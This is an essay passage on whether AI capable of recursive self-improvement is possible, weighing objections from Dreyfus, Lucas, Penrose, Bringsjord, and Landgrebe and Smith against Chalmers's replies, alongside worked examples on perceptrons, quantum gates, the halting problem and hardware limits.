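Their main argument for the Classical view is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. One would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, but a designer could easily build a network that had one thought and lacked the other. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though such a network might be the hardware on which a Classical mind runs.

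Chalmers was among those who disagreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn. In the notes to his list of *papers on AI and computation*, he describes a 1990 experiment in which he trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones, and the reverse. The network worked on compressed codes, each representing a sentence as a pattern spread over many units, and learned to make the change systematically. He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn underestimated what these distributed codes can do. The experiment is good evidence that a network can respond to structure, but it covers only one grammatical change and provides little evidence about how people do it.

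### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist in following rules, even unconsciously. Someone who needs a rule for everything will need another rule for when and how to apply each one. This regress must stop somewhere. If it stops at things people do without rules, skilled behaviour need not rest on rules at any level.

Dreyfus made a similar argument about context. A knife on a table means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. A person is already in one of these situations and sees the knife accordingly. A program that starts from isolated facts has to work out which situation it is in, but the facts it would use are ambiguous until it has identified the wider situation. Programmers can supply some of the background by hand, but Dreyfus doubted that they could ever list everything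 that might become relevant.

One of Dreyfus's examples was STUDENT, a 1960s program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT split each sentence at words such as "equals" and tried to form equations it could solve. Because it always treated "times" as multiplication, it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as one quantity multiplied by another. It worked only in a restricted setting where every sentence was sure to express an equation, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think the method would extend to ordinary English.

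He sorted intelligent activities by how far people can formalise them. Noughts and crosses was easy to program, while chess was formal but too large to work through completely. He put solving riddles, translating ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns in the last group, and listed no kind of program that would work for them. But he left open whether a machine could start out like a child and learn such skills.

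A research programme based on learning already existed. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that by 1956 could learn to sort patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what single-layer perceptrons could not do, such as compute parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd).

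The difficulty appears with only two inputs. Let a unit fire when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*, where each input *x* is 0 or 1 and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on the connections. To detect an odd number, the unit must stay silent for no inputs, fire for either input alone, and stay silent for both:

0 ≤ *θ*, *w*₁ > *θ*, *w*₂ > *θ*, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

The two middle conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *θ*, which contradicts the last condition. Adding one hidden unit, *h*, between input and output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are active, and the output unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* is greater than 0.5.

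Minsky and Papert's proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, which Rosenblatt had discussed. Most researchers nevertheless considered the whole approach finished, and by 1970 it had almost no funding. Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame this on a philosophical prejudice in favour of analysing everything into simple elements. They also note that symbolic programs were proving theorems while perceptrons had trouble telling horizontal lines from vertical ones. In 1972 Dreyfus had passed over this work because he thought it had produced nothing interesting.

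### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that the brain doesn't follow rules, but points out that Dreyfus allows it may still be a mechanical system that relies on subsymbolic processes. If it is, Dreyfus's arguments give no reason to deny that people can build artificial systems with the same kind of processes and use them to simulate the brain. The emulation argument requires the brain to be a machine, but not of any particular type.

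The reply is sound, but it only removes an objection and leaves open how hard such systems would be to build. Dreyfus had also conceded that a digital computer could in principle calculate the brain's continuous physical and chemical processes step by step. He complained that the calculation would not explain how the mind works. That may be true, but for Chalmers's purposes an emulation only has to behave like the brain.

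Subsymbolic systems also affect the later steps of the argument, where each generation designs the next. Rosenblatt thought one could find a system that develops an ability without first knowing the logical structure it requires. Dreyfus and Dreyfus likewise say that a programmer can write a learning algorithm without a theory of the skill the computer will learn. If they are right, a system could create a more intelligent successor without understanding intelligence, which makes Good's recursion easier to start. But a designer without a theory has to find improvements largely by trial, and Chalmers's "hill-leaping" seems to require more understanding than that.

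The Dreyfuses did not think networks were the complete answer. In a passage that circulates under the title *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain*, they suggest that intelligence may require an organism that has its own purposes and picks up others from the culture it lives in. If so, both networks and symbolic programs still had "a very long way to go". Chalmers's reply about subsymbolic processes does not address this, but his later answer to Heylighen does, by saying that an emulation could include the body and its surroundings.

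### Neural networks as a test case

Both sides can be tested on an existing system, the large language model. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through many layers, which multiply them by weights and combine information from different tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the weights, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions.

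No programmer chose the model's weights, and most of them do not correspond to any rule a person could state, so its design is not classical in the symbolic sense. The model is still entirely classical in the digital sense, because a Turing machine could carry out each of its multiplications as an operation on digits.

It is uncertain whether language models should be classified as symbolic systems. Tokens are symbols, and many models write out steps of reasoning and then use what they have written. The text is a store of expressions that the model creates and acts on, much as in Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon could argue that training has produced such a system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue that the network implements a Classical architecture. Good answers alone can't settle the question, because two systems may give the same answers by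 different processes. Researchers would have to find out what happens inside the network when it processes a sentence that is new to it.

Dreyfus's objection was therefore partly right and partly wrong. He was right that researchers would not get far with ordinary language by writing down rules and facts, and right to stress learning and pattern recognition. But neural networks on digital computers now translate between languages, solve riddles and work out from context what "times" means, all tasks for which he could name no suitable program. Programs that did not learn also did better at chess than his argument suggested. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by searching huge numbers of positions.

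The results of 2026 are more directly relevant to a singularity because they concern AI research itself. Systems whose rules nobody wrote are already helping to build their successors, although METR questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. Their involvement is good evidence that a system can contribute to the recursion without being the kind of program Dreyfus attacked.

It is much weaker evidence that such systems could continue the recursion alone. METR based its estimate on easily checked tasks, which lie towards the formal end of Dreyfus's classification. Choosing which problem to work on, or noticing that an odd result matters, is closer to the judgement of relevance that he thought formal methods could not capture. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Dreyfus might take that as support for his view, but it is equally possible that the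 models only need more training of the right kind. It is also unclear how much the models depend indirectly on human bodies and culture, since they learned from text written by people who have both.

### Analog and neural computation

Not all computers are digital. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* mentions the differential analyzers of Turing's time, later known as analog computers, which solved systems of equations by integrating continuous functions. In such a machine, a smoothly varying quantity, such as the rotation of a shaft, can represent a variable in the equation. The machine solves the equation through the movement of its parts, without writing any numbers as digits.

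In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that the brain computes in a general sense, but that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. They define digital computation as the processing of strings of digits, and analog computation as the processing of continuous signals. A neuron either sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, or does not, but they don't think this makes neural computation digital.

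Piccinini summarises the reasons in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021). Neural computation generally depends on how often neurons fire or on exactly when they fire. Neither is a property of a string of digits. The string 1011 is the same whether a machine reads it in a second or in an hour, but a neuron that fires four times in a second sends a different signal from one that fires four times in an hour. Neural signals are not continuous either, because they consist mostly of all-or-none spikes. Piccinini allows that some neural processes may turn out to be digital, or nearly so, which he regards as an empirical question.

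Part of the dispute is about definitions. The philosopher Corey Maley calls a representation analog if some physical quantity rises and falls with the thing it represents, even if it does so in steps. A firing rate that increases with the brightness of a light would qualify. Piccinini agrees with Maley that the brain is an analog computer under this definition, and on both his own account and Maley's, the brain is not a digital computer.

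In Chalmers's argument, the sequence begins with the creator of the first AI+, who may be human or artificial. If this is right, a system that creates intelligence need not be digital, because people build AI with brains that are not classical computers in the digital sense. Enhanced people with living brains would also be non-digital creators of intelligence, although this doesn't show that they could keep improving.

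A brain need not be digital for a digital computer to emulate it. Suppose that the voltage across a neuron's membrane returns to its resting level at a rate proportional to its distance from that level. After one time constant, the distance has fallen to 1/e, or 0.3679, of its initial value. A digital computer can approximate this smooth decline in small steps. Ten steps give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.3487, which is about 5% too low. A hundred give 0.3660 and a thousand give 0.3677, with errors of about 0.5% and 0.05%. The programmer can make the error as small as the task requires, but smaller errors take more computing.

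Small errors can grow when many neurons affect one another, so the simulation may eventually diverge from what a particular brain would have done. Chalmers's definition of emulation allows this, because it requires patterns of behaviour to match only approximately. Brains are also noisy, and the same person would not behave identically twice.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer is non-classical in the physicist's sense. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for each value. The probability of measuring either value is the square of its amplitude's size. A program consists of operations, called gates, that change the amplitudes.

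A common gate, the Hadamard gate, turns amplitudes (*a*, *b*) into ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2). A qubit that is certain to be 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). After one Hadamard gate they are (1/√2, 1/√2), so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If nobody measures the qubit and it passes through the gate again, the result is

((1/√2 + 1/√2)/√2, (1/√2 − 1/√2)/√2) = (1, 0).

The qubit is certain to be 0 again because the two ways of reaching 1 cancel. This never happens with two flips of an ordinary coin. Quantum programs gain their advantage from such cancellations, but anyone can work out the result here with pencil and paper.

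The same arithmetic describes larger machines. A machine with *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. No real computer could store the amplitudes for 300 qubits, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine is an idealised device with unlimited time and memory, so the number of amplitudes does not affect what it can compute.

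A Turing machine can compute every function that a quantum computer can. Suppose a quantum computer answers every instance of some yes-or-no question correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. A Turing machine can calculate the probability of "yes" closely enough to tell whether it is above or below one half, and then give the more probable answer. This works for any program whose gates have amplitudes that a Turing machine can calculate, as the gates in standard quantum programs do. A function whose answers are numbers or texts reduces to a series of such questions, one for each bit of the answer.

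A quantum computer may be much faster than a classical one at some tasks. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the prime factors of a number in time that grows roughly as the cube of its number of digits. The best known methods for classical computers take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, although nobody has proved that a better method doesn't exist. Lov Grover's algorithm gives a smaller gain for searching unordered possibilities. To find one item among a trillion, a classical computer needs about 500 billion checks on average, and Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000.

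Such gains could matter to a singularity because Chalmers's premises set time limits. An ordinary computer that needed a million years to find a design would eventually succeed, but not within decades. Large searches remain hard even with Grover's algorithm, however. A design with 80 independent yes-or-no choices has 2⁸⁰ versions, and the algorithm cuts the search to about 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion. Every two additional choices double the number of steps. A quantum computer that searched designs in this way would therefore still reach diminishing returns, though later than a classical computer would.

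Even if neurons turned out to work like qubits, the result about Turing machines implies that such a machine could still calculate their behaviour, however slowly. Penrose's argument that minds are not computational therefore requires a physical process that no quantum computer of this kind could reproduce.

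## Could the system be non-computational?

A non-computational system would have to do something that no Turing machine could do. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single Turing machine can work out, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that starts at zero and counts up until it reaches a negative number never does. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Anyone who knew whether this program would stop would also know whether the conjecture is true.

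Suppose someone had written a program, HALTS, that takes the text of any program and any input for it, and correctly replies "stops" or "runs forever". They could then easily write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program and uses HALTS to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If HALTS replies "stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If HALTS replies "runs forever", CONTRARY stops.

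When CONTRARY is given its own text, it runs forever if HALTS outputs that it stops, and it stops if HALTS outputs that it runs forever. HALTS is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A computer can still do half of the task, because it can run any program and report when it stops. But if the program is still running after a year, there may be no way to tell whether it will ever stop.

A device that could always tell correctly whether a program halts would be non-computational, but its answers alone could not prove this. For any list of a hundred programs, some simple program prints the hundred correct answers, even if nobody knows which program it is. Any finite record of answers could therefore have come from an ordinary computer. Showing that a brain or a machine is non-computational would require a theory of how it works or a mathematical argument about what it can do.

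### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas offered a mathematical argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). It starts from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the formula is true.

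Lucas then applies the theorem to machines. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. In principle, someone could write these down as rules and axioms, and whatever the machine can produce as true would be a theorem of the resulting system. So if the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true, and Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Lucas (2003) later acknowledged in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines more directly, but he preferred Gödel's because it also raises the question of truth.

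Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with its own Gödel formula. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes of a 1949 discussion in Manchester between Turing and others, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a definite rule generates all these formulas, so a machine could produce them too. Lucas replies that a machine with this rule built in still corresponds to some formal system, and that a person can find the formula this system cannot prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name one machine and stick to it.

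The main objection is that people can't establish that they are consistent. A person can see only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and the system can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the formula is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person were such a system, she couldn't prove her own consistency either, so she would have no advantage over an equivalent machine.

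The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its Gödel formula. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", since people drop them when they notice them and don't go on to affirm everything. This is a good reply to Putnam, but it doesn't show that anyone can know human reasoning is free of hidden contradictions. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. He thinks people have to assume their own consistency for thought to be possible at all, but that assumption could still be false.

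The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* also covers a further difficulty, raised by Paul Benacerraf. Constructing the Gödel formula for a system requires a detailed understanding of that system, and the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. People could then be machines that are unable to find out which machines they are. C. H. Whiteley mocked the supposed human advantage with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

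Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out a singularity. Lucas allows that people might one day build a system of "valves and relays" so complex that it gets Gödel's questions right. He would call such a system a mind, and no longer a machine in his sense of the word. Chalmers's argument requires only that people can build the system, whatever they call it.

### Penrose's version

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose gave a new version of the argument that does not require anyone to work out which machine they are. It goes roughly as follows.

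1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that she is sound, meaning that she proves only truths. On the supposition that she is F, she can therefore conclude that F is sound. She can conclude the same of F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F.
3. She can then see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this formula.
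5. But under the supposition, her reasoning is the reasoning of F′. So F′ both can and cannot prove the formula, and the supposition is false.

Chalmers, in a note in his list of *papers on AI and computation*, calls this a novel argument that many commentators overlooked, though he thinks it fails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers the second step the most vulnerable and tries to show that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. There is also historical evidence against the claim. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose distinguishes such correctable errors from results that mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. But Kempe's proof convinced competent mathematicians for eleven years, and they would have needed a way to tell at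 the time that it was not unassailable.

Penrose inferred from this argument that the brain must use a physical process that no computer, not even a quantum computer, could simulate. Such a process would require new physics. He proposed that it occurs in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, and expected a future theory to show that something non-computable happens when a quantum superposition collapses to a single outcome.

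There is little independent evidence for this. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to have much influence on whether a neuron fires. He added that Penrose named no change in the connections between neurons that only quantum processes could cause. Penrose accepted that neurons fire classically. Tim Maudlin doubted that even a sound Gödelian argument would support these claims about physics. The case for a non-computational brain therefore depends mostly on the mathematical argument, which depends on an assumption about human soundness that there is good reason to reject.

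### Chalmers's conditional reply

Chalmers can also grant all of Penrose's claims, including that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes. Even then, Penrose's argument gives no reason to think people couldn't build artificial systems that use the same processes. These systems would not be computers, but they could be as intelligent as humans and design better successors.

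This reply assumes that the process follows laws and that people can learn to harness it. Penrose accepts the first assumption. The second has some support, because every developing embryo shows that ordinary matter can be arranged into a brain. But people have children without understanding how a brain works, and engineers might need a very long time to isolate the process and build with it.

The emulation argument, which puts human-level AI within centuries, assumes that computers can closely simulate any physical process. If Penrose were right, they could not simulate the brain this way. An emulation would have to contain the non-algorithmic process itself, and would be more like an artificial organ than a program. The steady improvement of computers would then be little help in predicting when people could build one. No one knows whether more of the process, or a better arrangement of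 it, would produce more intelligence. So Chalmers's reply defends the possibility of a non-computational singularity but gives no reason to expect one within his time limits.

### Can a computer create something beyond a computer?

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argues that a sequence of machines would get stuck below the human level. He sorts systems by what they can compute. Turing machines and their equivalents belong to level M2, and systems that can do more belong to level M3. An M3 system might, for instance, complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, as a machine would in a speed explosion without physical limits. It could run any program and find out whether the program ever stops.

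As Chalmers summarises it, Bringsjord's main argument is that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, so a sequence that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A secondary argument is that humans are at M3 and AI is limited to M2, so AI cannot reach even the human level.

The main argument relies on simple mathematics. Suppose that program A writes program B. Running A, then running B on a given input, is itself a step-by-step procedure, so B cannot compute anything that is not Turing-computable. The same is true of any program that B writes, and of every later program in the chain.

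Chalmers first replies that a system's computational class does not determine its intelligence. If humans are at M2, so are mice and apes, yet intelligence varies enormously between a mouse and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the range possible at M2.

Systems within M2 can differ greatly in ability. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a computer could in principle work through them all and play perfectly. A beginner, a grandmaster and a perfect player are far apart in skill, but a Turing machine could reproduce the moves of any of them. The same is true of entire lives. A being whose senses deliver a million bits a second for a hundred years receives about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. The number of possible input streams is 2 raised to that power, which is finite. There is therefore a table that lists the best response to each stream, and a Turing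 machine could look up the answers. Nobody could build this table, so real systems have to find good responses with limited time and memory. They can get much better at that without leaving M2.

Conversely, a box that only solved the halting problem would belong to M3, but few people would call it intelligent. Class would also be useless for measuring progress across any sequence of designers, because neither M2 systems nor M3 systems of this kind could reach the next level by programming. If engineers gave computers access to such a box, Turing's proof would apply again, and no machine with a box could solve the halting problem for all machines with boxes.

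Bringsjord could say that designers at M2 might be unable to *find* the best designs, even though those designs are also at M2. That may be true, but it is a doubt about the proportionality thesis. Nothing in the theory of computation suggests that the limit is anywhere near human intelligence.

Chalmers also holds that an M2 system might be able to create an M3 system. The proof that it cannot covers only creation through the system's internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If there are non-computational processes in nature, an AI that can observe and manipulate them might build a machine that uses them. Its instructions to a factory would be computable, and the physical materials would supply the non-computational processes.

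Random numbers are a more familiar example of how a machine could build something it cannot simulate. An infinite series of fair coin flips is almost certainly not Turing-computable, because all possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while there are too many possible series to number this way. A computer-controlled factory could nevertheless attach a radioactive source to a detector. If radioactive decay is truly random, the device will produce a series that no program could reproduce, even though the factory only followed its instructions. The device is not an M3 system in Bringsjord's sense, because random bits do not help to solve the halting problem.

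An AI that built a real M3 device would have trouble checking its answers. If the answer was that a program stops, the AI could run the program and wait, but it would have no general test for an answer that a program runs forever. To trust those answers, it would need a well-supported physical theory of why the device worked. No such theory currently exists, because nobody has found a physical process that exceeds a Turing machine in this way.

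In reply to Bringsjord's secondary argument, Chalmers says there is little reason to place humans at M3, since the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail. He adds that if humans were at M3, engineers could presumably use the natural processes responsible too, so AI would not have to stay at M2. This last reply again assumes that people can harness the process, so it is weaker than the other replies, which do not.

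Bringsjord has also appealed to observation. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, compares belief in a singularity to religious faith without evidence. As evidence against that belief, it cites the fact that "a sharp toddler" of the day used natural language far better than any machine. Fifteen years later, language models hold conversations that no toddler could follow, so this observation now supports belief in a singularity.

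### Understanding, bodies and culture

Other critics think that intelligence involves more than information processing of any kind. Awret reports that Susan Greenfield regards the brain as non-computational and consciousness as crucial for understanding, values and wisdom. She accepts that replacing neurons with artificial parts is conceivable, but considers the scenario meaningless in practice. Heylighen emphasises the body, arguing that nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years, and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasises culture, and thinks that information depends so much on context that intelligence is hard to define.

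Chalmers answers that his argument never equated intelligence with information-processing. Anyone who thinks understanding is what matters can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. People could then create AI with human-level understanding by emulation or artificial evolution, and improve it by extending the method. They could expect the improved systems to create systems with even greater understanding. If bodies and culture are essential, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems.

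The argument keeps its form under this substitution, but each premise needs new support. It is fairly plausible that someone who understands more can design better programs, but those programs may not understand more themselves, particularly if understanding requires consciousness, as Greenfield thinks. Researchers can test and select for understanding if it affects what a system can do. If it has no such effect, Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence leaves it out anyway.

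Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levels off. According to Chalmers, the only reason he gives is that values require a rich environment, which an embodied AI would have. Chalmers's point seems right, but learning through a body and a culture takes time. A robot that learns by handling objects has to wait for the objects to move, however fast its processor is, and a community of robots might need years to develop and test new ideas. A faithful simulation of the world would avoid some of these delays. The need for bodies and culture could slow an explosion of AI without preventing it, and it would slow enhanced humans less because they already have both.

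### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps. The main ones are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
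3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith require more of a complex system than having many parts. It must also be "non-ergodic", meaning that averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information, and "non-Markovian", meaning that what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. They conclude that no predictive model can fit the data such a system produces. Arkady Plotnitsky made a related objection in the symposium, denying that people can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers gave the estimate of up to three centuries for a full emulation in his reply to Plotnitsky.

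Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that the task is impossible in practice with current techniques. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but offer no proof that other types cannot exist. He notes that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, in a work that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, call complex systems algorithmic and reject the claim that such systems are incomprehensible.

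He also asks why the model would have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. There is also no single standard brain to copy. People differ widely in intelligence, and an AI only has to perform somewhere within the human range. Many AI researchers aim to reproduce what the brain does by any method that works, not only by emulating it.

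A program can get a system's individual values wrong and still behave like the system, so exact prediction may matter little. In one simple example, almost any number *x* between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If two series start 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about 33 steps the series are unrelated. No measurement with an error of that size could predict the fortieth value. Yet both series will spend a third of their time below 0.25, and they share every other long-run pattern too.

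Landgrebe and Smith would be right that the brain is a harder case, because behaviour depends on particular memories that an average leaves out. But a simulation does not have to use averages. It can update each part according to the current state of the others, and store as much of the past as necessary. Language models already use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one.

Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as calling mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition" for human-level AI, so language is an important test. They argued that machines could not master it because there was no distribution from which to draw adequate training material. Developers trained models on a vast amount of ordinary text anyway, and those models can discuss almost any subject fluently. One can deny that this fluency is mastery, but it is much more than their argument would have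 led anyone to expect.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to systems that, in Landgrebe and Smith's words, "operate inside a computer". A drug or a genetic change can alter a brain without anyone having a predictive model of the whole brain. Penrose's argument has the same limitation, because an enhanced human brain would keep whatever non-algorithmic process it already had. Both arguments are objections to a singularity in software and would leave biological enhancement as a possible route.

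### Non-physical processes

Chalmers suggests that perhaps the most important remaining objection is that the brain may not be a mechanical system, because something non-physical affects what it does. This view fits most naturally with interactive dualism, which René Descartes defended in the seventeenth century. Interactive dualists hold that the mind is not physical but changes what happens in the brain, and therefore behaviour. Chalmers's reply to Penrose does not answer this objection, because it assumed that the crucial process was a physical mechanism.

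Interactive dualism alone would not make AI impossible. If the non-physical process were computable, a program could reproduce its effects on the neurons. If it were not, people might still create it artificially, perhaps by building a physical structure of the kind that minds naturally accompany. Chalmers says it is not obvious that the process could be either emulated or created. If both are impossible, human-level AI may be too.

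Enhanced humans would already have the non-computational process, so they would not need to create it. But if part of a person's intelligence were non-physical, then drugs, genetic changes and implants could improve only the physical part, and the rest might stay the same from one generation to the next.

Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for the strong form that this objection needs. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a simulation couldn't reproduce its role. The effects of drugs and brain injuries on thought are weaker evidence against dualism than they seem, since a dualist can say that the mind needs a working brain just as a pianist needs a working piano. The stronger evidence is that neuroscientists can explain why a neuron fires by the movement of charged particles across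 its membrane, and have found no neurons that fire without a physical cause. But they have never followed all the neurons involved in a human decision, so they could have missed a small non-physical influence.

Each time a computer learns to do something that once required a person, it shows that the behaviour does not depend on a non-physical process that computers lack. Computers can now write essays, prove theorems and help design other AI systems. This does not refute interactive dualism, but it leaves fewer kinds of intelligent behaviour for the non-physical process to explain.

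## Does the material a system is made of affect how far it can improve?

If intelligence is a physical process, more than one material may be able to support it. This claim, known as substrate independence, does not imply that intelligence can improve equally far and equally fast in every suitable material.

The material a system is made of can affect both how long each generation lasts and how much each generation gains. A computer built from brass gears, for example, could run any program that a laptop can if it had enough memory. But if the gears take a second for each step and the laptop takes a billionth of a second, the gears need about 32 years to do what the laptop does in one second. Only the laptop would be much help in designing a successor within the decades that Chalmers allows.

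### Neurons and chips compared

Five properties of a material are especially important for repeated improvement: how fast its signals are, how large a system can grow, how much energy it uses, whether anyone can copy it exactly, and how easily a designer can inspect and edit it. The table compares the human brain with digital hardware, using Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, as the example.

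| Property | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres a second along a nerve fibre; a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre; about 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Size | About 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms | 208 billion transistors on a chip, and thousands of chips can work together |
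| Energy use | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for one chip |
| Exact copying | No known method | Routine |
| Inspecting and editing | Slow, partial and often destructive | Engineers can read and change every stored number |

The speed of signals in a material limits how large a system can be without long delays between its parts. At 120 metres a second, which is faster than most fibres in the brain, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 250 kilometres. A much larger brain would have longer delays between its distant parts, while a computer linked by optical fibre could span a city with a shorter delay than a human brain has now.

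The brain is far more energy-efficient than computers, but how much more depends on the method of counting. Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times what the brain uses. A cruder count gives a much smaller gap. If each neuron has 10,000 connections and fires once a second on average, the brain handles about 4 × 10¹³ signals between neurons per joule. A B200 performs about 4.5 × 10¹² simple 8-bit operations per joule, roughly a tenth as many. The true gap depends on how many operations it takes to reproduce what one signal does, which nobody knows.

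Exact copying and easy editing may matter more for an intelligence explosion than speed or energy. A developer can copy a model a thousand times, change each copy in a different way, give all of them the same test and keep the best. A neuroscientist cannot restore a brain to its state before an experiment, and no two brains are alike. The essay *Is the mind a program?* adds that evolution builds new brain mechanisms that make use of whatever is already there, rather than separate modules, so a change to one is likely to disturb others.

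Digital models are also hard to understand. An engineer who can read a billion weights may not know what most of them do. But the engineer can still improve the model by trial and error, as long as each trial takes few resources and can be undone.

### Mortal computation

Low energy use and exact copying may be hard to combine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of power so that the same program will run identically on different machines. He calls such a program immortal because it survives the loss of any particular machine.

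An analog device could use far less power by exploiting the physical quirks of its parts. Suppose engineers try to set two connections to strengths of 0.50 and 0.30, but on one device they come out as 0.48 and 0.33. A network that learns on this device will adjust its other connections to compensate. On a second device with different errors, the same settings would not work properly. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. *Mortal Computation* (2023) applies the idea to both living and artificial systems, and argues that human-level AI may require it.

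A mortal device can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a younger device to imitate its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital copies can study thousands of different datasets and average the changes to their weights. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said that this makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. A rough calculation supports this. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which a fast network link of 400 billion bits a second can send in 40 seconds. Speech, at about 40 bits a second, would take more than 12,000 years.

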